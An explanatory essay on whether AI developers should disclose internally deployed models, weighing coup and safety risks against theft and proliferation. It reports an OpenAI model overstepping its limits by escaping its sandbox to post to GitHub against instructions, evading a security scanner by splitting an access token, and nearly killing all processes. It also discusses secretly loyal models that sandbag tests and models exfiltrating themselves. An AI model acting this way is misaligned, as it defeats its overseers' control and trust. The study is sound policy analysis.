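# Transparency about internal AI deployment versus security and proliferation concerns

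## Internal AI systems and who can see them

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company also sells the model. Frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models (such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), usually use a new model for their own research and engineering before releasing it. Some models are never released. Outsiders know mainly what developers choose to tell them about these systems, and people who work on AI policy disagree about how much developers should disclose. Some want more disclosure so that no small group can gain power or take serious risks in secret. Others argue that disclosure reveals secrets to rivals, thieves and hostile states, and so contributes to proliferation, the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to more actors.

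AI companies were deploying models internally before the practice became a subject of debate. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) collects the few cases that were public at the time. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and Meta used TestGen-LLM only on its own Instagram and Facebook platforms. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) adds an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and that the company did not plan to release for months.

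Developers delay release partly to test and refine their models. They also have a commercial motive, because a model that can do the work of scarce AI researchers may be worth more inside the company than on sale, where competitors could buy it too. Stix and colleagues expect this motive to strengthen until developers keep some of their best systems in-house permanently, though they concede that the evidence for this is limited.

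### Two definitions

Definitions of internal deployment differ. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same words. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) does not require exclusivity. It counts a model as internally deployed when its developer uses it for "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's own AI research, development or operational infrastructure. The tasks it lists are AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the systems that all of this runs on.

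The narrower, exclusive definition of internal deployment leaves out OpenAI's own use of its coding tool Codex, because customers can use Codex too. Yet OpenAI has disclosed that its research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. A fault in a model that helps train its own successor matters just as much if customers can also rent that model. Charnock and colleagues make this point about most of what overseers would want to know, such as how much autonomy a model has inside the company and what controls apply to it.

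Their definition also has a borderline case, though. Kwon and Casper worry about companies that apply a powerful system to detailed records of their users' behaviour to keep those users engaged. That is a high-stakes internal use, but it is not obviously a privileged task, since it shapes a product rather than the company's AI research.

Charnock and colleagues suggest a separate term, "unreleased models", for models that few or no people outside the developer can use. Outsiders cannot easily judge how capable such a model is, so they cannot judge how much harm a thief could do with it.

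### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. According to its system card (the developer's description of a model and its test results), early signs in training suggested very strong capabilities. Anthropic therefore held its first 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before widespread staff use, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. An early version went into internal use on February 24, 2026.

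The public learned of the model by accident a month later, when the journalist Beatrice Nolan reported on March 26 that Anthropic had left a draft announcement and close to 3,000 other unpublished files in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store. The company blamed human error in setting up its publishing software and confirmed that a small group of early access customers was already trying the model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*).

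Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, exactly six weeks after internal use began. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says the model was available internally for "at least six weeks" before the announcement.

Even then Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. In testing, Mythos Preview had found and exploited software flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. That skill would be as valuable to attackers as to defenders, so Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the model for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical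 software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. On October 6 the company announced that existing members would move into one tier of a broader programme for security professionals that also covers newer models.

Under the exclusive definition, Mythos Preview stopped being an internal deployment when the first customers received it, at some point before March 26, though its work inside Anthropic did not have to change that day. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the risk report that accompanied the April announcement, describes the model as widely deployed internally across research, model training, security and deployment safeguards.

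Whether a deployment is called internal or public can also determine when a developer owes the public a discussion of its risks. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic missed such a deadline. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, seemed to require a published discussion within 30 days of some internal deployments. The post's stronger argument is that the early release to a few customers may have counted as a public deployment, which would have made the discussion due immediately. Anthropic published on April 7. The policy's text is ambiguous, and the post may be misreading it.

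### How internal use differs from public use

Kwon and Casper compare internal and external systems on three points: configuration, access and stakes.

Configuration, meaning how the developer sets a model up, can make the same model pose quite different risks inside the company than in public use. A public model has usually been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it runs behind content filters and usage limits. Inside the company, researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Internal systems may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do.

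Stix and colleagues called their 2025 account speculative because no developer had published much about its internal set-up. The Mythos documents now allow a partial check. They show that Anthropic had a helpful-only version and used it in some of its risk evaluations. Staff also used Mythos Preview extensively as an agent that carried out long tasks by itself, in some settings without frequent human involvement. The model could not manage access controls, but Anthropic accepts that the model had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions considered in the risk report. The company monitored internal use and confined some of it to closed-off computing environments.

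Customers reach a model through a metered, logged interface with limited permissions, while employees may be able to change the model's standing instructions, behavioural guidelines or connected tools. An employee with those permissions could direct the system toward a harmful goal, either deliberately or through a badly written instruction. Employees can also link several models so that one selects which others to use, and the combination may behave in ways that no single model did in testing.

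The stakes are higher mainly because internal deployment shapes later models. Kwon and Casper describe it as "upstream" of public products because, when a developer's best model helps design and train the next one, choices made inside the company determine what the public will use later and how soon.

Outsiders can also learn about a product on the market without the developer's help, because users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. Kwon and Casper argue that information about internal systems comes only from the company, and only when the company decides to release it. That is slightly too strong, since information also gets out by accident, as it did in the Mythos leak. AI Frontiers notes that in July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models belonging to the developer xAI. But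 accidents such as a misconfigured blog reveal little about how a model behaves in use. Anthropic's own staff were the people in a position to observe Mythos during monitored internal use, and IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* draws attention to Anthropic's admission that the most concerning behaviours appeared only then, after the 24-hour review.

### What a developer could disclose

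Charnock and colleagues sort possible disclosures into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For the dispute about secrecy, a slightly different division into five kinds of information is more useful, because a model and the document that governs its behaviour raise separate problems.

**Existence and capabilities.** The most basic fact about an internal model is that it exists, followed by its test scores and its lead over models on sale, particularly in fields such as cyberattack. The March leak revealed little beyond this kind of information.

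Information about internal use includes the tasks staff give the model, how long it works without human steering (seconds, hours or days), roughly how many employees may use it, and how much computing power it uses. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report what share of the computing power they spend on running models internally goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the previous month, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

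A **model specification** sets out how a model should behave and whose instructions it should follow. Anthropic calls its version a constitution, OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and both are public. Internal versions of a model may not behave as the published specification describes, however. Stix and colleagues point out that a company can put a system to work at any stage of development, including before training it to follow the document.

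**Safeguards** are measures, such as monitoring and access limits, that detect or block harmful acts by a model or its users. Charnock and colleagues distinguish these from the training methods that shape a model's general behaviour. Describing those methods will seldom reveal a specific weakness, but a detailed account of a monitoring system might show someone how to get past it.

Anthropic published its Mythos risk report, a written assessment of the dangers its models pose and its measures against them, with some passages redacted. It said that some of these passages would increase the risk of misuse and that others would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. An internal "Stress-Testing Team" and technical employees more broadly could read the full text. Anthropic also promised the full text to some external reviewers and planned to ask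 every reviewer whether the redactions were appropriate.

**Weights and algorithmic insights.** Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Algorithmic insights are knowledge of how to train better models, and they can leave a company in a document or a conversation. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, treats both as targets for theft. It adds that a company can stop misuse by customers or staff by switching a model off, but the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist. Insights can be stolen without the weights. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design their models. The disclosures that Charnock and colleagues propose include neither weights nor insights, though a federal bill introduced in the United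 States in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy obtain weights on request.

These kinds of information can overlap. Telling a competitor exactly where in the training process a developer uses a model discloses a use, but it may also reveal a method.

### Who could receive it

An overseer is any person or body outside a developer's management that is meant to check it. A developer can inform overseers by publishing to the whole world, or by confidential disclosure, which means giving information to named recipients who may not pass it on. The possible recipients, from the widest circle to the narrowest, are these:

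- The public, which includes journalists and independent researchers, and also competitors and foreign intelligence services.
- Regulators, such as the European Union's AI Office or California's Office of Emergency Services. Some recent laws require developers to report to them on internal use.
- Legislators, who may receive information second-hand. California's law allows state officials to pass developers' reports on to the legislature.
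- Cleared officials, meaning government employees with permission to see classified information.
- Evaluators, who test models or review a developer's claims about them. Some are private organisations, like METR, and others belong to governments. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, government bodies among them, to test for dangers that included cyberattack and loss of control.
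- The board of directors, which supervises the company's management.
- Staff, above all those who work on safety.

The order reflects each group's distance from the company more than its size. A developer's technical employees can outnumber its directors, and an employee may know more about a model than any official.

Customers are missing from the list because access to a model does not give them information about its internal use. By scanning its own software with Mythos Preview, a Glasswing partner learns a good deal about what the model can do, but not which parts of Anthropic's research the model carries out or who inside the company can change its instructions.

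## The case for telling outsiders about internal systems

People who want outsiders to know about internal systems worry mainly that a small group could use a hidden system to take power, and that a hidden system could cause serious harm before anyone outside the company knew it existed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue the first point in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought. They start from the long-standing fact that nobody can carry out a coup alone.

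### Why a coup might need fewer people

Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order or tell others about it. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on a book by Naunihal Singh to explain that plotters of military coups usually deal with this by trying to convince every soldier that the others have already joined. Most soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so they go along with whoever seems to be winning. A tenth of the army can be enough if it seizes the key buildings, announces victory on the radio and meets no open opposition. But the new rulers still need the rest of society to keep the country running. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back because so many people were unhappy with it.

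AI systems that could do these people's jobs would make their cooperation unnecessary. Davidson's starkest example is the US military. Its personnel are strongly loyal to the Constitution and would be very unlikely to help a president stage a coup, but current law might allow military robots to be programmed simply to obey the commander-in-chief.

Staff provide a similar check inside an AI company. According to Forethought, secretly tampering with a prominent model would be hard today because it takes a lot of technical work and someone would probably notice. Once AI systems do most of the company's research, an executive could have them do the tampering, and few human engineers might be left to notice.

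### From internal systems to political power

Forethought describes two ways the leaders of an AI project could exploit this position. They could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems for themselves and a few others, or they could train secret loyalties into the systems that everyone else uses.

Several trends could give a small group exclusive access to the best AI models. Frontier training runs are becoming so expensive that fewer companies will be able to afford them. A company whose AI can do AI research may pull far ahead of its rivals, and the human researchers replaced by that AI would no longer need the best models for their work. Developers also have good security reasons to keep skills such as hacking or weapons design from the public and from most of their own staff. A chief executive could still demand unmonitored access, perhaps by arguing that monitoring slows down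 important work. People with such access could use it to break into military systems, design new weapons or find legal ways to remove limits on their power.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve one person or group. A chief executive with obedient AI researchers could order them to build it into the next generation of models. Those models would help train their successors and could pass the loyalty on, until it reached systems that a government or army had bought. The army would test the systems it bought, but the tests might come too late, since a secretly loyal model could try hard to pass them.

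Forethought cites experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. It also admits that today's models deceive in basic, easily discovered ways, and that detection methods will improve. It worries that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or will not see enough of the model and its training data. This part of the argument is therefore a forecast about much more capable systems, and it may be wrong.

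Leaders might also be able to hide how far ahead they are. When Forethought published its paper in April 2025, no law required developers to tell the public what their internal models could do. A secretly loyal model could also deliberately do badly on tests, leading even outside testers to underestimate it.

Legislators, courts, employees and rival companies can act against a coup plot only if they know enough to suspect one. Forethought concludes that several independent parties should know about internal systems. Telling one party would not be enough, because Forethought's list of the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup includes heads of state and military officials as well as the leaders of AI projects. If a company told only the president, for example, it might be telling the person others most needed to check.

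A full coup would require many things to go wrong at once. The AI would have to surpass top human experts in fields such as cyberattack and military strategy. The routes that depend on loyal or hacked military systems would also require armies to automate much of their force. The case for disclosure holds even if there is considerable doubt that these conditions will be met. Forethought wants protections in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, and a group that already had a large secret lead would have little reason to agree to them.

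### What Forethought would have developers disclose

Forethought's list has five categories.

| Category | What the developer would share | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What its models can do in AI research, military research, cyberattack, strategy and persuasion, including models used only inside the company | Act before someone misuses the capability |
| Use | Who uses the systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power | Notice projects that have no legitimate purpose |
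| Model specifications | What it trained its models to do, and how well they comply | Object to a specification that would allow a coup |
| Safeguards | Its protections against AI-enabled coups | Judge the risk and put pressure on developers with weak protections |
| Risk assessment | Its own analysis of how likely such a coup is | Check the developer's reasoning |

If preventing coups were the only concern, Forethought would want developers to publish all of this. But it accepts that publication will sometimes threaten national security, help people misuse a model or give away intellectual property. For high-stakes uses such as military work and AI research, it therefore proposes that developers share details of use and full model specifications with trusted outsiders and publish redacted versions. It also suggests setting up AI systems to alert independent parties if someone asks for help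 with a coup.

Even sensitive information should reach a minimum set of recipients:

- a significant number of the developer's employees
- officials in the executive branch of government
- legislators, including several from every major party
- expert bodies, such as government AI safety institutes and independent auditors

Forethought would add academics, allied countries, civil society groups and journalists where possible. The requirement about parties matters because a governing party might keep quiet about a project that helped it stay in power, while opposition members would have strong reason to speak up.

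Most of these people could not tell whether the information they received was true. A legislator reading a redacted report cannot tell whether a missing passage contains a trade secret or evidence that the safeguards do not work. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors to have enough access to confirm that the information is accurate and that each redaction is appropriate. Anthropic took a voluntary step in that direction by promising some outside reviewers the full text of its Mythos risk report.

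The auditors' access is also the most sensitive part of the proposal. The five categories do not require a developer to hand over model weights or training methods. But auditors searching a model for secret loyalties would need comprehensive access to its internal workings and training data, and ideally to the training code and its history of changes. If a company refuses, Forethought proposes that an internal team do the deeper audit and outsiders do a shallower one. That protects the company's secrets better, but it relies on employees to investigate their own bosses.

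### The safety argument

A model can do serious damage even if everyone in charge of it means well. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, by Acharya and Delaney, describes three ways future internal models could escape control. A model might run unauthorised copies of itself on the company's servers, leak itself to the outside, or corrupt the training of later models. The first such failure could happen before release, in a system regulators have never heard of. Acharya and Delaney want the US government to see more of these systems through expanded evaluations.

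Kwon and Casper compare AI with industries in which regulators examine companies' internal work before a product reaches anyone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at nuclear facilities who can see monitoring data in real time. Drug companies submit detailed trial plans and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Most AI rules, by contrast, apply only once a developer releases a model.

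Giving a regulator the power to demand documents would not be enough to solve this. To show that a law covers a company, the regulator may need to know how much computing power the company used to train a model, what the model can do and how staff use it. But it often cannot demand that information until it has shown that the law applies. Kwon and Casper call this a circular problem, and it is a strong reason to make developers report without being asked.

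Rules that require companies to report accidents help only partly. A regulator that hears only about failures never learns what normal operation looks like, so it cannot recognise early signs of trouble. Internal models also change constantly. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be able to do much more, although no single change seemed important enough to report.

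The paper *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would argue that the deployment is safe. It would examine the means, motive and opportunity of both a model that misbehaves on its own and an insider who misuses one, so it could address concerns about both accidents and coups.

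Giving information about internal systems to one competent regulator with the power to act might be enough to prevent an accident, but preventing a coup requires that it reach people who do not answer to the same leader. Confidential reports to a single government agency could therefore be enough for safety without guarding against a coup.

Early disclosure could also have practical benefits. AI Frontiers suggests treating the months between internal use and release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use the new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers had anything similar. It also notes that developers have their own interest in avoiding disasters. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, public anger led to rules so strict that construction of new American nuclear plants stalled for decades.

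At least one developer accepts the general point. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI reports early signs that AI is accelerating its own development and accepts that effective governance requires visibility into how frontier capabilities are evolving. A company can easily agree to this in principle, but what matters is how much it tells outsiders and how soon.

### A pause that the public learned about afterwards

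In 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Outsiders then knew that the model existed and was very good at mathematics. About two months later, on July 20, they learned from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the company had temporarily stopped using it internally because of how it behaved.

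OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. When earlier models met a technical barrier, they usually gave up and returned to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one test, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the contest's rules require entries to be submitted on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then submitted its work to GitHub.

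In another case the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner stopped it after detecting an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them only when the program ran, so the scanner could not detect the whole token. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

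OpenAI paused internal use and built new tests from these incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. It then replayed some of the earlier tasks with the new safeguards and restored limited access. According to the July post, OpenAI restored access "several weeks" earlier. The post gives no date for the pause.

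In some ways this episode supports leaving developers alone. OpenAI's own monitoring found the problem, and the company published an unusually detailed account, apparently without any legal duty to do so. It reported no serious evasion of its safeguards since it restored access. There is no evidence that the delay in telling the public caused any harm.

But by its own account, OpenAI decided to resume by itself, and it also judged the results of its own test. The new safeguards missed some misbehaviour in the replay, all of which OpenAI rated low severity. In one of these cases, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on that machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. An independent evaluator might have agreed with the rating, but nobody outside OpenAI had the chance to dispute it before staff were using the model again. An earlier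 warning could also have helped other developers, since OpenAI expects them to face the same problems.

Some outsiders had already seen a result of the sandbox escape without an explanation from OpenAI. Several contestants read the model's submission before OpenAI took it down, and they used the method in their own entries.

### Who gets to use a powerful model

A developer can tell the public about a model and still decide alone who may use it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it limited to organisations it had chosen for defensive security work. A year earlier, Forethought had recommended a similar approach, in which strong hacking capabilities would go first to those who secure critical systems, and several parties would monitor how they used them.

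The restriction was sensible, but it left Anthropic to decide which software and services mattered most, and whom it could trust with a tool that was also useful for attack. No legislature had set the criteria. Organisations outside the programme had to wait for better defences, and foreign governments that needed the model to protect their networks depended on Anthropic's judgement. Other developers will face the same choice as their models improve, and some may favour their allies or customers over the organisations most at risk.

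Disclosure lets people challenge decisions about who gets access, though it does not settle who should make those decisions. Because Anthropic announced the model, an excluded organisation could ask for access and a critic could question the list of partners. Neither could have done so if Anthropic had kept the model entirely to itself and used it only to strengthen its own position.

### Objections

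A leader who is willing to overthrow a government would also be willing to file false reports or stop reporting. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed protections, but argues that some would be hard for a leader to remove alone, because legislators, auditors and others who relied on the information would resist losing it. A sudden end to the reports would also be a warning. And many people who might seize power are probably opportunists, who would take the chance if they had it but would not spend years creating one. Disclosure makes it less likely that anyone gets that chance without others noticing.

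Forethought also hopes to build agreement now, while nobody knows who will be ahead when the technology matures. That uncertainty gives even powerful people a reason to want protection against everyone else.

None of this fully guards against a developer that lies. Kwon and Casper point out that recent laws in California and New York call for developers to summarise their internal risk assessments but provide no independent way to check them. If many employees know the facts, one of them may expose a false report. That protection weakens as AI replaces employees, which is also when a coup becomes easier. Forethought wants human staff to keep influence over development even after the company could replace them, but it does not explain how to make a company pay for staff it no longer needs. Disclosure is therefore a better defence against opportunists than against a determined plotter who already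 has a large lead and a model that can fool auditors, which is another reason to start early.

People who know about a danger may have no power to stop it. An evaluator could discover that a company was using an unsafe internal model and be able to do no more than write a letter of concern. Disclosure alone doesn't solve this problem, and Forethought treats sharing authority as a separate task. It recommends strong independent boards, and contracts that let governments and companies veto each other's most dangerous projects. Regulators could also require approval before certain kinds of development. Kwon and Casper list possible penalties for breaking the rules, including fines that rise with revenue, a ban on external releases until internal systems comply, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent those systems.

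Each of these powers depends on someone finding out that there is a reason to use it. OpenAI could act quickly because it knew about the problem and had the authority to pause the model. A regulator would need the same knowledge and authority.

Outsiders may need access to comparable AI as well as information about it. A legislature that knew all about a company's system for political strategy could still lose to a company using it. When such capabilities are not public, Forethought recommends giving trusted outsiders the same access as the company's executives and the head of state. If that is impossible, outsiders should at least be able to monitor how others use the system.

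Disclosure might provoke the concentration of power it is meant to prevent, and this is the objection Forethought leaves most open. A government that learns how far ahead a company is may decide to take over the project. Forethought itself says a takeover could make a coup more likely. A single national project would have no equally advanced rival to audit its models for secret loyalties, and it would have less commercial reason to share its best systems. The government and the army would also depend on one supplier.

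Governments have already begun to act on what they see. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the US government issued a directive three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model for general use in the same class as Mythos. An executive order from the week before provides for a nominally voluntary preview in which the government sees certain models before any other trusted partner. The threshold for inclusion is classified.

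Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes a reported 30-day review in which submitted models would be kept in high-security environments with limited employee access. If the report is accurate, the review could show officials more while reducing the number of company employees who can see anything. Forethought puts those employees first on its list of people who should know.

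These measures fall far short of seizing a company. The directive also followed a public launch, so it does not show that confidential reports lead governments to intervene. But it suggests that secrecy about internal systems offers limited protection against a takeover, because a company that sells or announces its models will eventually reveal its lead.

Forethought advises against a single national project unless one is necessary to reduce other risks, which it might do by easing the race between companies and improving security against theft. If a government creates one anyway, legislative committees and courts should oversee it, and ideally allied countries too. They could do that only if they already understood what the government was taking over. The danger of a takeover is therefore a reason not to limit information about internal systems to the executive branch. Informing legislators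 from every party would make a secret takeover harder, though it would not stop one that most of them supported.

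## The case for keeping internal systems secret

The case for secrecy rests on three claims: the secrets are worth years of progress, each disclosure makes a leak more likely, and nobody can undo a leak, which may give the secrets to someone far worse than the company that lost them. Disclosure adds to the risk because every legislator, auditor or official who learns about an internal system is another person a spy could learn about it from.

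Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the first full statement of this case in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do anything the human brain can do, which he thought American companies might build within a few years. His concern was theft by foreign states, above all China. He did not argue against telling overseers, and he wanted the US government deeply involved because he thought no company alone could keep out a determined intelligence service. Anyone who uses his argument against disclosure also has to argue that spies could steal from an overseer as well as from the developer.

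### What the secrets are worth

Aschenbrenner thought developers needed to protect algorithmic insights sooner than model weights. Stealing GPT-4 without knowing how OpenAI made it would not have helped China much. But he believed researchers were already working out the methods that would lead to AGI, so a company that waited until it had AGI would protect them too late. He estimated that these methods could be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more computing power.

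*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. That is a gain of nearly three times a year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8). At this rate, a tenfold saving in computing power equals a little over two years of ordinary algorithmic progress and a hundredfold saving equals more than four, so the secrets are worth years of progress if Aschenbrenner's estimate is right.

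The trend is weaker evidence for secrecy than it looks, though. Aschenbrenner himself says that AI researchers published nearly everything until about 2022, so most of the measured gains came from methods that anyone could read about. The figure also combines many separate improvements, and a thief might get only one or two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate how much damage any particular theft would do, and they take no position on which insights companies should protect. They point out that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others might stay valuable for years.

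In Aschenbrenner's historical example, the physicist Enrico Fermi found in 1940 that graphite could slow neutrons well enough to be useful in building an atomic bomb. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him to keep the result secret, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Early the next year a German physicist, Walther Bothe, measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work. The German project had no published result to check against and chose heavy water instead, a mistake that Aschenbrenner says doomed it. That may overstate the effect of one measurement, since a weapons programme can fail for many reasons. Still, the example shows why people concerned with security worry about revealing facts that look minor, because knowing that an approach works can save a rival a great deal of time.

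### How methods get out

A developer can keep its model weights on a few well-guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff. Some of the most valuable methods can also be explained very briefly. In an example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, someone could have given away the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

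For the RAND report, 20 experts, most of them in security, rated how easily different attackers could carry out different kinds of theft. The attackers ranged from amateurs with $1,000 to state operations with a thousand people and up to $1 billion. The report lists 44 kinds of attack, six of which were not in RAND's earlier study of model weights. Five of those six involve watching people or getting them to talk. For example, a former employee may take knowledge to a new job, a stranger at a conference may steer a friendly conversation toward a secret, or someone may read a researcher's screen. In a 2016 experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, testers at 46 companies tried to obtain sensitive information by looking around and succeeded in 91 percent of attempts.

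RAND's main remedy is to divide up the information so that few people know all of it. The more employees or contractors who work with an insight, the greater the chance that one of them will leak it. The same is probably true of overseers, whose staff also attend conferences and change jobs. If an agency collected reports from several developers, thieves could also find them all in one place.

An overseer adds less risk when more people already know a secret. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that thousands of people at the leading developers could see the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks. If 2,000 people know something, telling ten officials increases the number of possible leakers by 0.5%. But Aschenbrenner thought that only dozens of people at a company needed to know the key details of any one breakthrough. If a developer cut the number to 50, telling the same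 ten officials would increase it by 20%. The security argument against disclosure therefore becomes stronger as companies guard their secrets better.

Aschenbrenner's best evidence that companies can improve their security comes from trading firms. People in the industry told him that an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough information to wipe out a firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets.

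### Four kinds of harm

A leak can do four different kinds of harm, and each comes from a different sort of information.

Of a developer's secrets, model weights are the most immediately useful to a thief, who can run the model without doing any research and can remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the stolen copy. Aschenbrenner worries most that China could steal a model capable of doing AI research just as such models were about to speed up the field. China could then use it to catch up at once, and both China and the United States would be under pressure to skip safety work. Hardly anyone proposes giving weights to overseers, but even a report that a model exists could alert thieves that it is worth stealing. The Cipher Brief's opinion essay *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* calls theft of unreleased models the real risk to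 the United States, because they are ahead of anything on sale and may be able to speed up AI development.

Leaked methods take longer to use, but they can improve many models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model toward the answers people prefer. Someone who had stolen it before it was published could have improved every language model they trained from then on. They would not have gained a working model, though, so they would still have needed computing power, data and skilled engineers. This kind of leak therefore matters most when it reaches a capable company or state. The exceptions are some techniques for improving a finished model, which are cheap enough for a small group to apply to a model that anyone can download.

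Information about safeguards could help a person or a model evade them. A list of the patterns that trigger an alert could help much more than a statement that a company monitors internal use. But even very little information may be enough to evade a safeguard, since OpenAI's long-running model got past a security scanner that had just stopped it.

The fourth harm is that disclosure could signal rivals to speed up, even if nobody steals anything. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought that the Chinese government probably did not yet take AGI seriously enough to make extreme efforts to steal it. News that an American company had a model doing most of its research might change that. Redaction does little to prevent this, because the model's existence and abilities are what people worried about coups want to know. But developers now send this signal themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and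 OpenAI with its geometry result. A confidential report would add to what rivals learn from such announcements only if it leaked.

### Known thefts and breaches

The 2023 breach at OpenAI fits RAND's account well. According to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, the hacker learned about the design of OpenAI's models by reading an online forum where employees discussed their latest technology. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

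US prosecutors say that a Google employee, Linwei Ding, stole files from the company. According to the indictment, which Aschenbrenner quotes, Ding copied source files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to an outside account, which avoided immediate detection. Aschenbrenner thinks Google caught Ding only because he then started prominent companies in China.

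Rivals can achieve the same result legally through recruitment. Friends told Aschenbrenner that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had emailed almost everyone named on the research paper for Google's Gemini model and offered them senior jobs. This account is second-hand, but it shows how even a list of authors can help a rival.

Anthropic exposed its Mythos announcement by accident, and such mistakes are common. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that in more than 11 percent of reported US data breaches, the organisation itself unintentionally disclosed the data.

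None of these leaks came through an overseer. The closest case was in 2025, when a US government staffer accidentally exposed access to xAI's internal models, but that person was apparently not responsible for overseeing xAI. These few cases don't show that overseers are safe, because overseers have so far received few secrets of this kind and successful spying may leave no public trace. Because spying may stay hidden, the cases also don't settle whether Aschenbrenner was right to predict in 2024 that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period which has now passed.

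Governments have lost other secrets. Aschenbrenner notes that hackers took 22 million security clearance files from the US government. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues trace a breach at the Office of Personnel Management, which held such files, to credentials stolen from a subcontractor. Aschenbrenner still thinks only governments have the expertise and legal powers to protect AGI from other states. He may be right, but a government that can help guard a company's data centre could still mishandle the company's reports.

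### Security, trade secrets and embarrassment

Developers can have reasons for secrecy unrelated to national security. OpenAI's leaders told employees about the 2023 breach that April, but not the public or the FBI. Two unnamed people familiar with the incident told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that the executives did not go public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the breach a threat to national security.

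By this account, national security was not OpenAI's reason for keeping quiet. Telling the FBI would have given competitors no information, and the FBI might have checked the executives' belief about who the hacker was. The executives may have thought the breach was too minor to report, but their silence also spared the company questions about its security. After the breach, Aschenbrenner, then an employee, wrote to the board that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop China and other countries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him but denies that his security concerns were the reason.

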